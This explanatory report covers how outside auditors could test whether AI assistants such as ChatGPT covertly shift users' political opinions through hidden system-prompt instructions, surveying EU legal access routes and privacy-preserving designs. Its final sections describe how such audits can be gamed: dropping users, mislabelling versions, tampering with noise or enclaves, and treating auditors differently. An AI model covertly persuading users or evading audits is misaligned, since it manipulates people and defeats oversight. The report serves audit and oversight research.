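Published totals can support a causal estimate. Eight US states with enough data held primary elections in May, and 22 others held them later. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compares how the share of political conversations changed in the two groups from April to May, and estimates that a primary raised that share by 0.1 percentage points, or about 20 percent. Of 210 topics, only two rose more in the states with May primaries. The analysis needed no access to conversations, because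 the election calendar supplied the comparison group.

The published data show how an election affected what people asked Claude. They contain no opinions, so an influence audit can't use them to measure how Claude affects what people think.

### Why exposure isn't influence

The number of people who discuss a subject with an assistant gives only a rough upper limit on the assistant's influence. If nobody discusses the subject, the assistant is unlikely to have changed many minds about it, but if many people do, the assistant may have changed their views a lot, a little or not at all. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyzes only conversations, not what people do afterward. They also say it can't prove that a behavior is absent, so an auditor who finds no cluster of persuasive conversations can't conclude that there were none.

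A share of conversations also doesn't show how many people were exposed. If the UBI assistant had mentioned the policy in a random 3.4 percent of conversations, someone who held ten a week for the eight weeks would have had a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one mention. Only 60 percent of the group saw one. Some people had fewer conversations, and mentions were probably concentrated among people who often discussed money. An auditor can't tell those situations apart without counting people.

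Correlations within conversations don't establish that the AI influenced the user. In Oxford's early results, Claude's warmth was correlated with more positive users, and its refusals and disagreements with users who pushed back. Warm replies may cheer users up, but Claude may also reply more warmly to users who are already cheerful. Claude's warmth and the user's mood could also both depend on the task, since planning a party is more pleasant than disputing a bill.

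An auditor could ask the model to judge each user's political opinion from the text, but most users never state one, and a hidden instruction can affect which users do. Someone who writes "good point" may only be polite. The provider would also end up with a record of what its users believe, which a private audit should avoid.

### What an influence audit would add

The easiest addition is a label showing which version of the assistant produced each conversation. Anthropic Insights already accepts facts that a program computes, such as the number of messages, so it could probably handle a version label too. METR's study came close to this because its sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model. METR could therefore compare the two periods, though without random assignment.

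With randomly assigned labels, an auditor could quickly show what an instruction makes the assistant say. Suppose the ordinary assistant mentions UBI in 0.5 percent of conversations and the suspect version does so in 3.4 percent. About 350 conversations from each version, all with different people, would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Detecting the resulting shift in opinion takes thousands of people, even under the best design. An auditor could therefore run the smaller test of the assistant's behavior first, then decide whether the larger test of its effect is worth running.

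A private tool would have to report the version and the answer together, because separate totals can't show whether one version mentioned UBI more often. *SHIP* (2026), which compares a newer private method with Urania and others, notes that earlier work mostly releases a separate noisy count for each attribute.

The auditor would next need to add a survey, because opinions have to be measured outside the chat. Each person's answers would have to be linked to the version of the AI they used and to their conversations, which show whether they encountered the argument. An enclave could match the records and release only totals. People would have to consent to this linking, which is more intrusive than a survey or an analysis of chats alone.

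Finally, the privacy budget must cover a person across all their conversations, survey answers and later analyses. Cheu and colleagues at Google plan to address part of this by attaching an encrypted identifier to each upload, which would let the enclave gather one person's data for a week, say, and limit its total effect on the results. For an influence audit, the program could reduce all of a person's conversations to a single yes or no on whether the assistant ever argued the suspect position, so that a heavy user would count no more than anyone else.

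Measuring exposure this way would use little of the budget. Suppose the versions are public and the auditor uses 0.8 of a total ε of 1 to measure changes in opinion and 0.2 to measure exposure. By the same calculation as before, detecting the UBI effect with noisy totals would take about 6,500 people instead of 6,200. Noise would typically shift the measured difference in exposure between the versions by about 0.3 percentage points, while the real difference in the UBI experiment was 51 points.

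The Recorder system comes closest to what this design requires because it combines an enclave, a model that reads text, and limits on how often each upload counts. However, its model reads one upload at a time and keeps nothing from one to the next, and the system has no experimental groups or survey answers. Anthropic Insights has the relevant conversations and has already served outside researchers, but it lacks a formal guarantee and a way to follow people. An audit of a large assistant would need the strengths of both systems, and either a provider that agrees to build it or a regulator that requires it.

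## What access do outside auditors have now?

European law comes closest to requiring such an audit. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers and auditors access to data from the largest services, which will include ChatGPT from January 2027. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test the models themselves. Otherwise, an auditor needs an agreement with the provider or volunteers who will share what they see.

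| Route | Who may use it | What they can get | Experiments | Privacy | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, vetted researchers | Academics and some nonprofits, with a regulator's approval | Nonpublic data the provider already has | Results of past ones | The regulator sets conditions case by case | Researchers, who must publish free of charge |
| DSA, annual audit | A firm the provider hires | Data, systems and staff the audit needs | Tests of whether the provider complies, possibly on the live service | Data protection law and the audit contract | The auditor writes the report and the provider publishes it |
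| AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | The model and documents about it | Tests of the model | User data usually not needed | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Embedded evaluators | Organizations the provider accepts | What the provider agrees to show | Only if the provider agrees | The provider's terms | The evaluator, after any redactions |
| Volunteers | Anyone who can recruit them | What users can see, download or install | The auditor can randomize volunteers | Consent, and processing on the user's device | The auditor |

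### Does the DSA cover all of ChatGPT?

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the status for search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). ChatGPT is the first AI assistant with this status. Claude has no designation, so the DSA's special access rules don't apply to it. Grok is partly covered because it is built into X, which the Commission designated as a platform. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

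Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and it isn't clear that the designation covers them. The 159.1 million EU users OpenAI declared are for the search function, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the Commission's decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they leave open whether the chat function will get its own designation. They argue that the DSA may cover the chat function anyway, because OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and of "related systems," and the chat function could count as one.

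The Commission can therefore probably investigate the chat function, but OpenAI will probably object if a researcher requests data on conversations without a search. An auditor could avoid the dispute by requesting only conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, since a hidden instruction in the system prompt would presumably affect those too. But if the instruction also changes how often ChatGPT searches, the requested conversations with and without the instruction are no longer comparable, even if OpenAI assigned the two versions of the prompt at random.

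### What vetted researchers can request

Article 40 of the DSA, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces, gives researchers two kinds of access. Under paragraph 12, they don't need a regulator's approval to get data that is already public on the service. This is useful for studying Grok's public replies on X, but it helps very little with auditing ChatGPT's influence, because ChatGPT conversations are private. Paragraph 4 covers nonpublic data, which only "vetted researchers" can get.

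OpenAI's main EU office is in Dublin, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides who gets vetted access to ChatGPT data. Its guide, *Article 40 DSA* (2025), says applicants must belong to a research organization, which can include a nonprofit that does scientific research. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The research must concern a systemic risk, meaning a wide-reaching harm of the kinds the DSA lists. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) includes harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes" among these, and hidden political persuasion would fit that well. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the provider a "reasoned request" that specifies what data to hand over and how.

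Researchers may request any type of data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the detailed rules, gives examples that include individual users' exposure to content and data on the testing of new features, "including the results of A/B tests" (randomized comparisons of two versions of a product). These examples appear in the regulation's preamble, which guides how people read the law but creates no separate right, so applicants must still show that they need the particular data.

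A vetted researcher can't make a provider run a new experiment. Article 40 lets a provider object that it doesn't have the data, as would be the case for an experiment it never ran, and the Commission's rules accept "non-existence of the requested data" as a possible justification. Regulators can use Article 40 to demand data they need to check compliance and to make a provider explain how it tests its algorithms, but the article doesn't mention ordering a test.

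Past A/B tests alone will seldom answer an influence auditor's question. Companies mostly use them to learn whether people like a feature or keep paying, so the results are unlikely to include anyone's views on UBI. The list of who received which version is more valuable, because outsiders can't randomize OpenAI's users themselves. If OpenAI has already done so, an auditor only has to collect those users' opinions. The Commission's rules anticipate combining such records with data from other sources.

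However, the process can take nearly eight months if everyone uses the full time allowed, even without an extension or court case. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application and can extend that. The provider then has 15 days to object, and the regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection. The provider can also ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, a provider who thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law.

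Because opinion shifts can fade within weeks and past opinions can't be measured later, an auditor should survey a panel of volunteers regularly, before applying for the version records. The provider can still look up old versions when the auditor applies. Each volunteer's survey app could keep the answers on the device until the records arrive, to avoid building a central file of political views in the meantime.

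The auditor also has to know what to ask for. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes how providers expect specific requests, while researchers can't see what data the providers hold. Providers must publish catalogues of their data, but these remain "highly superficial so far," according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Hogan Lovells' *Who gets to see inside?* (2025) describes companies' worries about "fishing expeditions" and researchers' fears that demands for precision will stop them from finding unexpected harms.

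An influence auditor could get around part of the problem by requesting a list of every experiment on ChatGPT's system prompt over a given period, with dates and group sizes. The request is precise, and the auditor can make it without knowing what any experiment was about. OpenAI might object that the list would reveal trade secrets. Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, but they are a reason to change how researchers get access, for example by adding confidentiality conditions.

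### The first applications

Researchers have been able to apply for data access since late October 2025 but have had little success so far. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026. Most were for social media data, and some concerned AI features. PPC Land reports that Germany's national regulator received eight applications by the end of 2025, six of which the applicants withdrew.

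DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that requested TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot that covered the procedure in detail. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026, finding that the team had failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team hadn't said enough about its independence from commercial interests or shown that it could keep the data secure. Since even a team with that much preparation was rejected, an auditor should expect to apply more than once.

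Accounts conflict on whether any researchers have gained vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on September 4 that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, was already using it to study Google's AI Overviews. On September 16, Bruns reported from Weller's talk that regulators had approved no applications for nonpublic data. Either way, the first researchers to request ChatGPT data will have few examples to follow.

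An influence audit would be harder to get approved than most requests because it concerns political opinions, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. Applicants must name a legal basis for using such data and show that they have assessed the risks to the people it describes. They also need a separate application for every provider, so comparing ChatGPT with Grok would take two.

### Secure rooms and secure enclaves

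The DSA protects privacy mainly by controlling how researchers access data. The regulator can let them receive files or require them to use a secure processing environment, where they can analyze data without taking it away. The provider or a third party can operate this environment. The operator must give each researcher their own login, record what they access and supply enough computing power for the project.

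A secure processing environment differs from a secure enclave, despite the similar name. Researchers in the environment can read individual records if the request allows it, and the rules don't require the system to hide the data from its operator. If OpenAI ran the environment and an auditor uploaded survey answers to match them with the version records, OpenAI could end up holding a file of its users' political opinions. The rules also don't mention differential privacy, so they don't require adding noise to the published results.

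The rules do allow a better arrangement. Applicants propose how to get the data, and the regulator may order "other access modalities" that the provider must set up or assist with. An auditor could propose a secure enclave run by a third party, or the joint encrypted calculation that Facebook used to measure ads. OpenAI would supply the versions, the volunteers' devices would supply the opinions, and the only output would be a noisy average effect.

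Such a proposal might be easier to get approved, because applicants must show that their request is proportionate, and one noisy number is much easier to justify than the records of 10,000 people. It would also make the work easier to check. Coimisiún na Meán says vetted researchers may not share the data with reviewers or with researchers outside the application. If the noisy totals were published, anyone could check at least the part of the analysis that starts from them.

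### The annual audit

Designated services must also pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives the auditing firm broader access than vetted researchers have. The provider must give the firm all the data it needs, including personal data, and access to staff, computer systems and test environments. The regulation also discusses how to audit chat functions built on large language models.

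They also come closer to allowing a new experiment. They define a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks" of whether the provider complies with the law. They call for audits of algorithms to include tests, which may take place in "production systems," meaning the live service. The provider must help the auditor carry out the tests and may not influence which ones the auditor chooses.

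An auditor could therefore argue for a randomized experiment on ChatGPT's users, but the legal case is uncertain. The examples of tests on a live service are data scraping and adversarial testing, in which someone tries to make a system misbehave, and neither changes what ordinary users see. The audit also has to check compliance, so the auditor would need to connect the experiment to one of OpenAI's duties. For example, if OpenAI concluded in its annual risk assessment that ChatGPT has no effect on political views, an auditor who doubted that could argue that only an experiment would settle the question.

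The auditor's incentives may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI will choose and pay the firm, and the audit will draw its criteria from the benchmarks OpenAI uses to monitor compliance. Auditors do sometimes contradict the companies that hire them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking users' ages across its site and rated it noncompliant on protecting minors for a second year. But judging a public policy is easier than insisting on an expensive experiment with a client's customers.

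Scott and Jahangir also found that companies now treat generative AI as a source of risk in almost every area. Google, for example, added risks from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. These reports assess companies against the risks listed in the law but don't establish whether users are safe. ChatGPT's first audit will cover a period starting around the turn of the year, and the auditor has up to a year from then to finish the report.

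A regulator might get an experiment more easily by negotiating. When the Commission investigates a company, it can accept promises and make them binding, as it did with AliExpress in 2025 on matters that included researchers' access to public data. OpenAI could offer a randomized study in the same way. A good time for one would be the release of a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks OpenAI must assess, since the law firm Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI has to assess those risks before such a release. Releasing the function to a random half of users first would show how it affects their opinions, at little extra cost to the company.

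Burges Salmon puts the maximum fine for violating the DSA at 6 percent of global annual turnover, so OpenAI has a reason to negotiate. But enforcement takes time, and the Commission fined the shopping site Temu two years after designating it.

### The AI Act

The DSA regulates services, whereas the AI Act also regulates the models behind them, so it covers Claude as well as ChatGPT. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, through a developer interface or other technical means. The Commission can use this power when a provider's documents aren't enough to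 determine whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and providers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models. One is harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. It concerns attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations or in ways that people can't easily detect.

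A hidden instruction in an assistant with millions of users fits that description fairly well. However, the code mainly covers what a model makes possible and whether the provider has adequate safeguards. A provider could study these things with paid volunteers before releasing the model. An influence audit has to establish what a particular service did to its users, and two versions of ChatGPT with different system prompts may run on the same model.

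Article 92 gives the Commission access to the model but does not explicitly let it run randomized experiments on a provider's users or survey them. The Commission's experts could use that access to build an assistant for volunteers, as Velez and colleagues did. If the Commission also obtained the provider's system prompt, the assistant would be much closer to the commercial product than anything an academic could build alone.

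The AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That ban would be hard to apply to a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in opinions on universal basic income.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact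 confidential information and ask for delays.

These four organizations are known for studying what AI models can do, whether they deceive their developers and how they work internally, not for studying public opinion. METR's October 2026 reports on the two companies, for example, were about the risk of misaligned models and the monitoring of AI agents. To measure effects on users, an evaluator would need the provider to agree to randomize users and to let someone ask for their opinions. Anthropic's research pilot gave academics summaries of conversations but included neither step.

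Embedded evaluators could still check for a hidden instruction in both versions of the assistant, a problem that randomization can't solve. With broad access inside the company, they could read the system prompts, check how the versions differ and watch the company assign the versions to users. An outside survey organization could then collect users' opinions without showing them to the evaluators, and neither group would need the other's expertise.

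### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best precedent for an influence experiment run jointly with a provider is a series of experiments that Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to work on with outside academics before the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a random group saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

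With that many people in two equal groups, an auditor could reliably detect an effect of about 0.037 SD, or about half that by also using people's earlier opinions. No study of an assistant without the provider's help has come close to this, so cooperation can make an audit much more sensitive. The terms were also better than in most industry research. The academics registered their plans in advance, took no pay from Meta and had the final say over what the papers reported.

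Michael Wagner, a communication researcher the project brought in as an observer, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but in *Independence by permission* (2023) he argued that they shouldn't be a model for future work. Meta had decided to allow the project, and the academics depended on its staff to access the data and understand how its systems worked. A company that can decide whether a study happens will probably refuse when it most expects a bad result.

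Bagchi and colleagues raised a more specific problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They found that users' exposure to misinformation fell by at least 24 percent while Meta's emergency changes to its ordinary feed were in force around the election. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than the feed usually showed. The randomization was sound, but the experiment's result may not apply to the feed before or after those changes.

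An assistant audit could go wrong in the same way, since a provider can change a system prompt far more quickly than Meta could redesign its feed. The agreement should therefore require the provider to keep both versions unchanged during the study, or at least to keep a dated record of every change. The first papers also came out nearly three years after the election, and most commercial assistants would go through several models in that time.

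### Working without the provider

An auditor who doesn't want to depend on a provider's permission can ask users for data instead. In a data donation study, volunteers download their own records from a service, such as their ChatGPT conversations, and share some of them with researchers. *Port* (Boeschoten and colleagues, 2023) describes software that opens the download on the volunteer's device, extracts only what the study needs and shows it to the volunteer before any data leaves the device. An influence audit might need only a yes or no on whether the assistant ever argued for the position it is suspected of promoting.

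Donated conversations show what the assistant said, but a fair comparison also requires knowing which version each person had and that it was assigned at random. European volunteers may be able to find out, because EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. If a provider records someone's experimental group with their account, that record is arguably personal data too, so volunteers could request it and donate the response. This would work for Claude as well as ChatGPT, though the provider might resist by claiming trade secrets.

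If the provider assigned the versions at random and the version didn't affect who volunteered, the comparison would be fair even among volunteers. When half of users get each version, an audit that uses earlier opinions needs about 5,600 people to detect the UBI effect without privacy noise. If only 1 percent of users get one of the versions, the audit would need about 141,000 randomly recruited people, because so few would come from the smaller group.

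A browser extension lets auditors run their own randomized experiments. Piccardi and colleagues ran one on X, without the company's involvement, during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025). For ten days, 1,256 volunteers used an extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed some volunteers more of these posts and others fewer. The changes shifted feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

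The same method could work on an assistant. Suppose an auditor suspects that ChatGPT is inserting arguments for a policy into its answers. A browser extension could remove those passages for a random half of volunteers and leave the answers unchanged for the other half. Any later difference in opinion between the two groups would measure the passages' effect on real users, without OpenAI's cooperation. The model that finds the passages would have to run on the volunteer's computer or in a secure enclave, because otherwise the auditor would receive every conversation.

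The filter in this design would miss some remarks and delete some innocent ones, and the answers might read strangely with sentences missing. Extensions usually don't work in phone apps, where people do much of their chatting. If the analysis took earlier opinions into account, a single comparison between two equal halves of 1,256 people could reliably detect an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. That is enough to detect the effect of slanted answers like those the Yale study tested, but not the effect of the hidden UBI instruction.

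With volunteers alone, auditors can also run their own assistant, like the one Velez and colleagues built, or switch a setting in people's real accounts, as the Princeton team did with memory.

### Matching the routes to the designs

The most informative design is an experiment in which a provider randomly assigns its own users to different conditions, but outsiders have less power to demand this than any other design. They can look for past experiments under the DSA and argue for a new one under the audit rules, but only an agreement with the provider clearly allows a new one today.

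The routes work better together. Volunteers can supply opinions and consent, vetted access can supply the versions, and an embedded evaluator can confirm what those versions contained. The table shows what each route could contribute to each design.

| Audit design | DSA, vetted researchers | DSA, annual audit | AI Act | Agreement with the provider | Volunteers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider randomizes versions | Past experiments only | Arguable, if needed to check compliance | No explicit power | Yes | No, but they may be able to request their own version records |
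| Extension changes answers for random volunteers | Not needed | Possible as a test | No explicit power | Not needed | Yes, mainly in desktop browsers |
| Auditor runs its own assistant | Could supply past system prompts, if the regulator approves | Could use the provider's test environment | Could supply the real model | Yes | Yes, with a publicly available model |
| Users switch a feature in their accounts | Could add usage records | Possible as a test | No explicit power | Yes | Yes, for settings the provider offers |
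| Auditor encourages random people to use an assistant | Could add usage records | Possible, but compares the whole product with its alternatives | No explicit power | Yes | Yes |
| Provider releases a change to some users first | Could supply dates and groups | Could supply dates and groups | Could supply model documents | Yes | Yes, if the dates and groups are public |

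## How could a private audit be gamed or go wrong unseen?

In an ordinary study, a researcher who doubts a result can open the data file and look for duplicate participants, missing groups or impossible answers. A private audit prevents this because nobody is supposed to read individual records, so it also hides mistakes and misconduct. If a provider entered a false list of versions, the auditor would still get a noisy average with a correctly calculated range around it, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

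### Missing users and wrong versions

Something similar happened to researchers studying misinformation on Facebook. The company gave them a huge dataset on how people interacted with links, with differential privacy noise in the counts. They had been using it for two years when the New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) revealed that it covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings Facebook could detect. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset didn't match Facebook's own report on its most widely viewed content.

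The privacy noise may have worked perfectly the whole time, because differential privacy has no bearing on who is missing from a dataset.

An independent panel had also revealed a discrepancy. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) compared Facebook's figures with browsing data from the research firm Nielsen. Fake news made up 10 percent of clicks in the faulty Facebook data, but 7 percent in both the corrected Facebook data and the Nielsen data for the same links. Until Facebook corrected its data, the gap could have had an innocent cause, such as a difference between phone and desktop users, so a panel can reveal a discrepancy without identifying its cause.

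The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably an honest mistake. But a provider under audit could leave people out on purpose. It can't see the survey answers, but it can read the conversations, so it could remove most of the measured effect by dropping users who had encountered the suspect argument.

Small omissions can be enough to distort an audit. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues prove in *P2NIA* that auditing the wrong population can bias a fairness estimate by as much as that population differs from the intended one. The same holds for an average opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, where changing 1 percent of a group can move the average by up to 0.01, nearly as much as the whole effect of the hidden UBI instruction (0.0116). They propose that the platform prepare a private dataset for the auditor, which fixes the mismatch only if the platform is honest.

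Wrong version labels are just as hard to see. If a fifth of the entries on the provider's list named the wrong version at random, an effect of 0.034 SD would appear as 0.020 SD. An audit of 6,200 people would then have about a 40 percent chance of detecting it, instead of 80 percent.

If the provider chose which users got each version, it could put easily persuaded people in one group or relabel users afterward. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the assignment. The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of accounts, which would no longer match if the provider changed the list. The auditor then publishes a random number, and a public formula combines it with each account's identifier to determine which version that account gets.

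To check that the provider's list of users is complete, the auditor can survey an independent panel, identify the members who use the assistant, and count how many of them are on the list. If 500 panel members use it and only 250 are on the list, something is wrong. Revealing the size of this kind of overlap was a privacy risk in Facebook's matching system, but a count with noise added would still reveal a gap that large.

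The provider might still not deliver the version that the formula assigned. An auditor can test this with accounts of its own, steering their conversations toward the suspect subject. These are a kind of canary, a planted test record whose correct answer the auditor already knows. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance of catching a provider this way as

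1 − (1 − qs)^k,

where s is the share of records that the provider tampers with, k is the number of canaries and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognize one. With 20 test accounts and a q of 0.8, an auditor would have a 97 percent chance of catching a provider that delivered the wrong version to a fifth of accounts. If it did so to only 1 percent, the chance would be 15 percent. The calculation assumes that the auditor can tell from an account's conversations which version it has.

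### Participants who lie

People can lie in any survey, but local privacy gives a liar more influence. In an ordinary yes-or-no survey scored as −1 and +1, m people who switch from neutral to dishonest answers shift the average of n people by about m/n. Under local privacy, someone with a tampered app can skip the randomization and send any report they like. The auditor has to magnify every report to correct for the noise, and so magnifies the false one too.

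Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, show that m dishonest participants can add an error of order

m/(εn).

Randomized response multiplies a dishonest participant's influence on the estimate by exactly (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is 2.16 at an ε of 1 and about 20 at an ε of 0.1. Provably, no method in which each person sends a single locally private message can do fundamentally better. The share of dishonest participants that makes an estimate useless is roughly proportional to ε, so stronger privacy (a smaller ε) makes the audit easier to sabotage. When a question has d possible answers, an attack can distort the estimated frequencies by a further factor of about √d.

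In the one-bit audit of 275,000 people, about 1,500 tampered apps that always reported "no match" could cancel the UBI effect. It would take about 3,200 people to do the same by lying about their opinions without tampering with the app.

Noisy totals limit how much false reports are magnified, but the audit is also much smaller. Among 6,200 people who each contribute a change in opinion, 36 liars in the suspect group could cancel the effect by reporting the largest possible change in the other direction. Capping each change at 25 points raises the number of liars needed to about 144, but a provider could still find that many among its employees.

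However, liars have to know which version they had to push the result in a particular direction. If the app locks every answer before the auditor publishes the random number that reveals the versions, false answers should fall about equally in both groups and mostly cancel. The auditor would have to give the provider the number confidentially at the start, and the provider would have to deliver the versions without showing users the formula's result. An accomplice inside the company could still tell liars which version they had. Inviting a random sample of the public, instead of letting people sign up, makes it harder to fill the survey with accomplices. Hiding the versions doesn't protect the one-bit method, because a tampered app can send "no match" without knowing its version.

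The danger also exists when several auditors pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies auditors who test a model on their own private examples and share only counts. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors found that a model flagged comments about Christians as toxic 23 percentage points less often than comments about Muslims. Adding two dishonest auditors who invented their counts made the model look fair.

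Discarding unusual results would also discard those of honest auditors who study unusual populations. Biswas and colleagues instead have all auditors report in rounds, limit how much each can contribute per round, and give less weight to those whose numbers are inconsistent with their own earlier reports. Even with 49 percent of auditors dishonest, their method never let a moderately or very unfair model pass. Nearly fair models were the hardest to protect, which is discouraging for an influence audit looking for an effect of 0.034 SD. The method also relies on dishonest auditors changing their numbers between rounds, so one who invented a consistent population might escape it.

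### Tampering with the calculation

Whoever publishes the result can change it and blame the random noise added to protect privacy. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) points out that this is a convenient excuse, because revealing the real noise would undo that protection.

A publisher could alter an audit's result and blame the noise added for privacy. That excuse is weak for the main result of a large audit. With 6,200 people and an ε of 1, the noise would cancel the UBI effect less than once in ten million audits. The excuse is much more plausible for a subgroup. Among 100 people, the noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.12 SD, so a publisher could subtract 0.1 SD from the estimate without arousing suspicion.

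In Biswas and Cormode's solution, the publisher proves that it generated the noise honestly, without revealing the noise. The publisher picks a long series of secret bits, each 0 or 1, and seals them cryptographically so that it can't change them. The publisher and a verifier then generate an equally long series of public coin tosses that neither can control. Wherever the coin comes up heads, the publisher must flip the matching secret bit. The sum of the resulting bits is the noise. The publisher can't choose the noise because it sealed its bits before the coin tosses, and the verifier can't work it out because those bits stay sealed. A further proof shows that the published figure is the exact total of the answers plus this noise. The method can't show whether those answers were true.

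Secure enclaves offer a more general check on the calculation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs a model and a set of tests inside an enclave, then publishes a signed record tying the result to fingerprints of the exact model, test code and test data. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that was tested. For an influence audit, the record would also have to include a fingerprint of the system prompt, or a provider could pass with one prompt and then use another.

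Their prototype cost about 22 times as much to run as the same model on a graphics chip, but they expect newer hardware to reduce that to about five times. Comparing two averages takes far less computing than running a language model, so cost would matter little if the enclave only handled survey answers.

The security of the hardware is a bigger concern. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000, largely from secondhand parts, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to prove what it is running. With that key, they could forge the proof for a program that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on a recent AMD processor. Intel and AMD don't consider their products meant to prevent such physical attacks, and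 Intel has said it can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update.

The attack requires physical access and control of the machine's operating system, both of which a provider has in its own data center. An auditor should therefore insist that the enclave run elsewhere, such as with a cloud company that has no stake in the result, and verify its location. The extra layer of encryption that Gascón and Raykova describe would keep people's answers secret if an enclave failed, but it wouldn't by itself show that the published result was correct.

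To check for ordinary programming errors, the auditor can run the whole system on invented records before the real survey. The records would have a built-in effect of, say, 0.1 SD, and the auditor would see whether the system reports that effect.

### Behaving well for the auditor

Even an honest calculation on complete data will mislead if the provider treats the people in the audit differently from other users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a platform can recognize an auditor's queries and answer them with a different model from the one its users get.

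A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), found that Meta had prepared for regulators' checks. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library to see how many scams it contained. According to internal documents, Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Staff reported in one memo that they had found no such ads in the last four days of the effort. Japan didn't impose the advertiser checks that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook." Meta says the tactic wasn't misleading, since staff removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is true of the ads they found, but regulators would have been wrong to assume that the rest of the platform was equally clean.

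Hiding the auditor's choices from the provider makes an audit harder to game. Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer a large set of queries and that the auditor retrieve a sample of the answers using private information retrieval, which prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor took. Suppose an auditor uses 400 queries, half about each of two groups, and the provider is 1 percentage point over the limit for unequal treatment. A provider that knows the queries could pass by changing two answers, and five canaries would catch the changes only 2 percent of the time.

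If the auditor instead draws the 400 from a set of 2,000, the paper's formula suggests that the provider would have to change about 220 answers to be 95 percent sure of passing, and five canaries would catch that 37 percent of the time. The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. If it changed only 10 of the 2,000 answers, it would have a roughly even chance of passing and would be no easier to catch than before.

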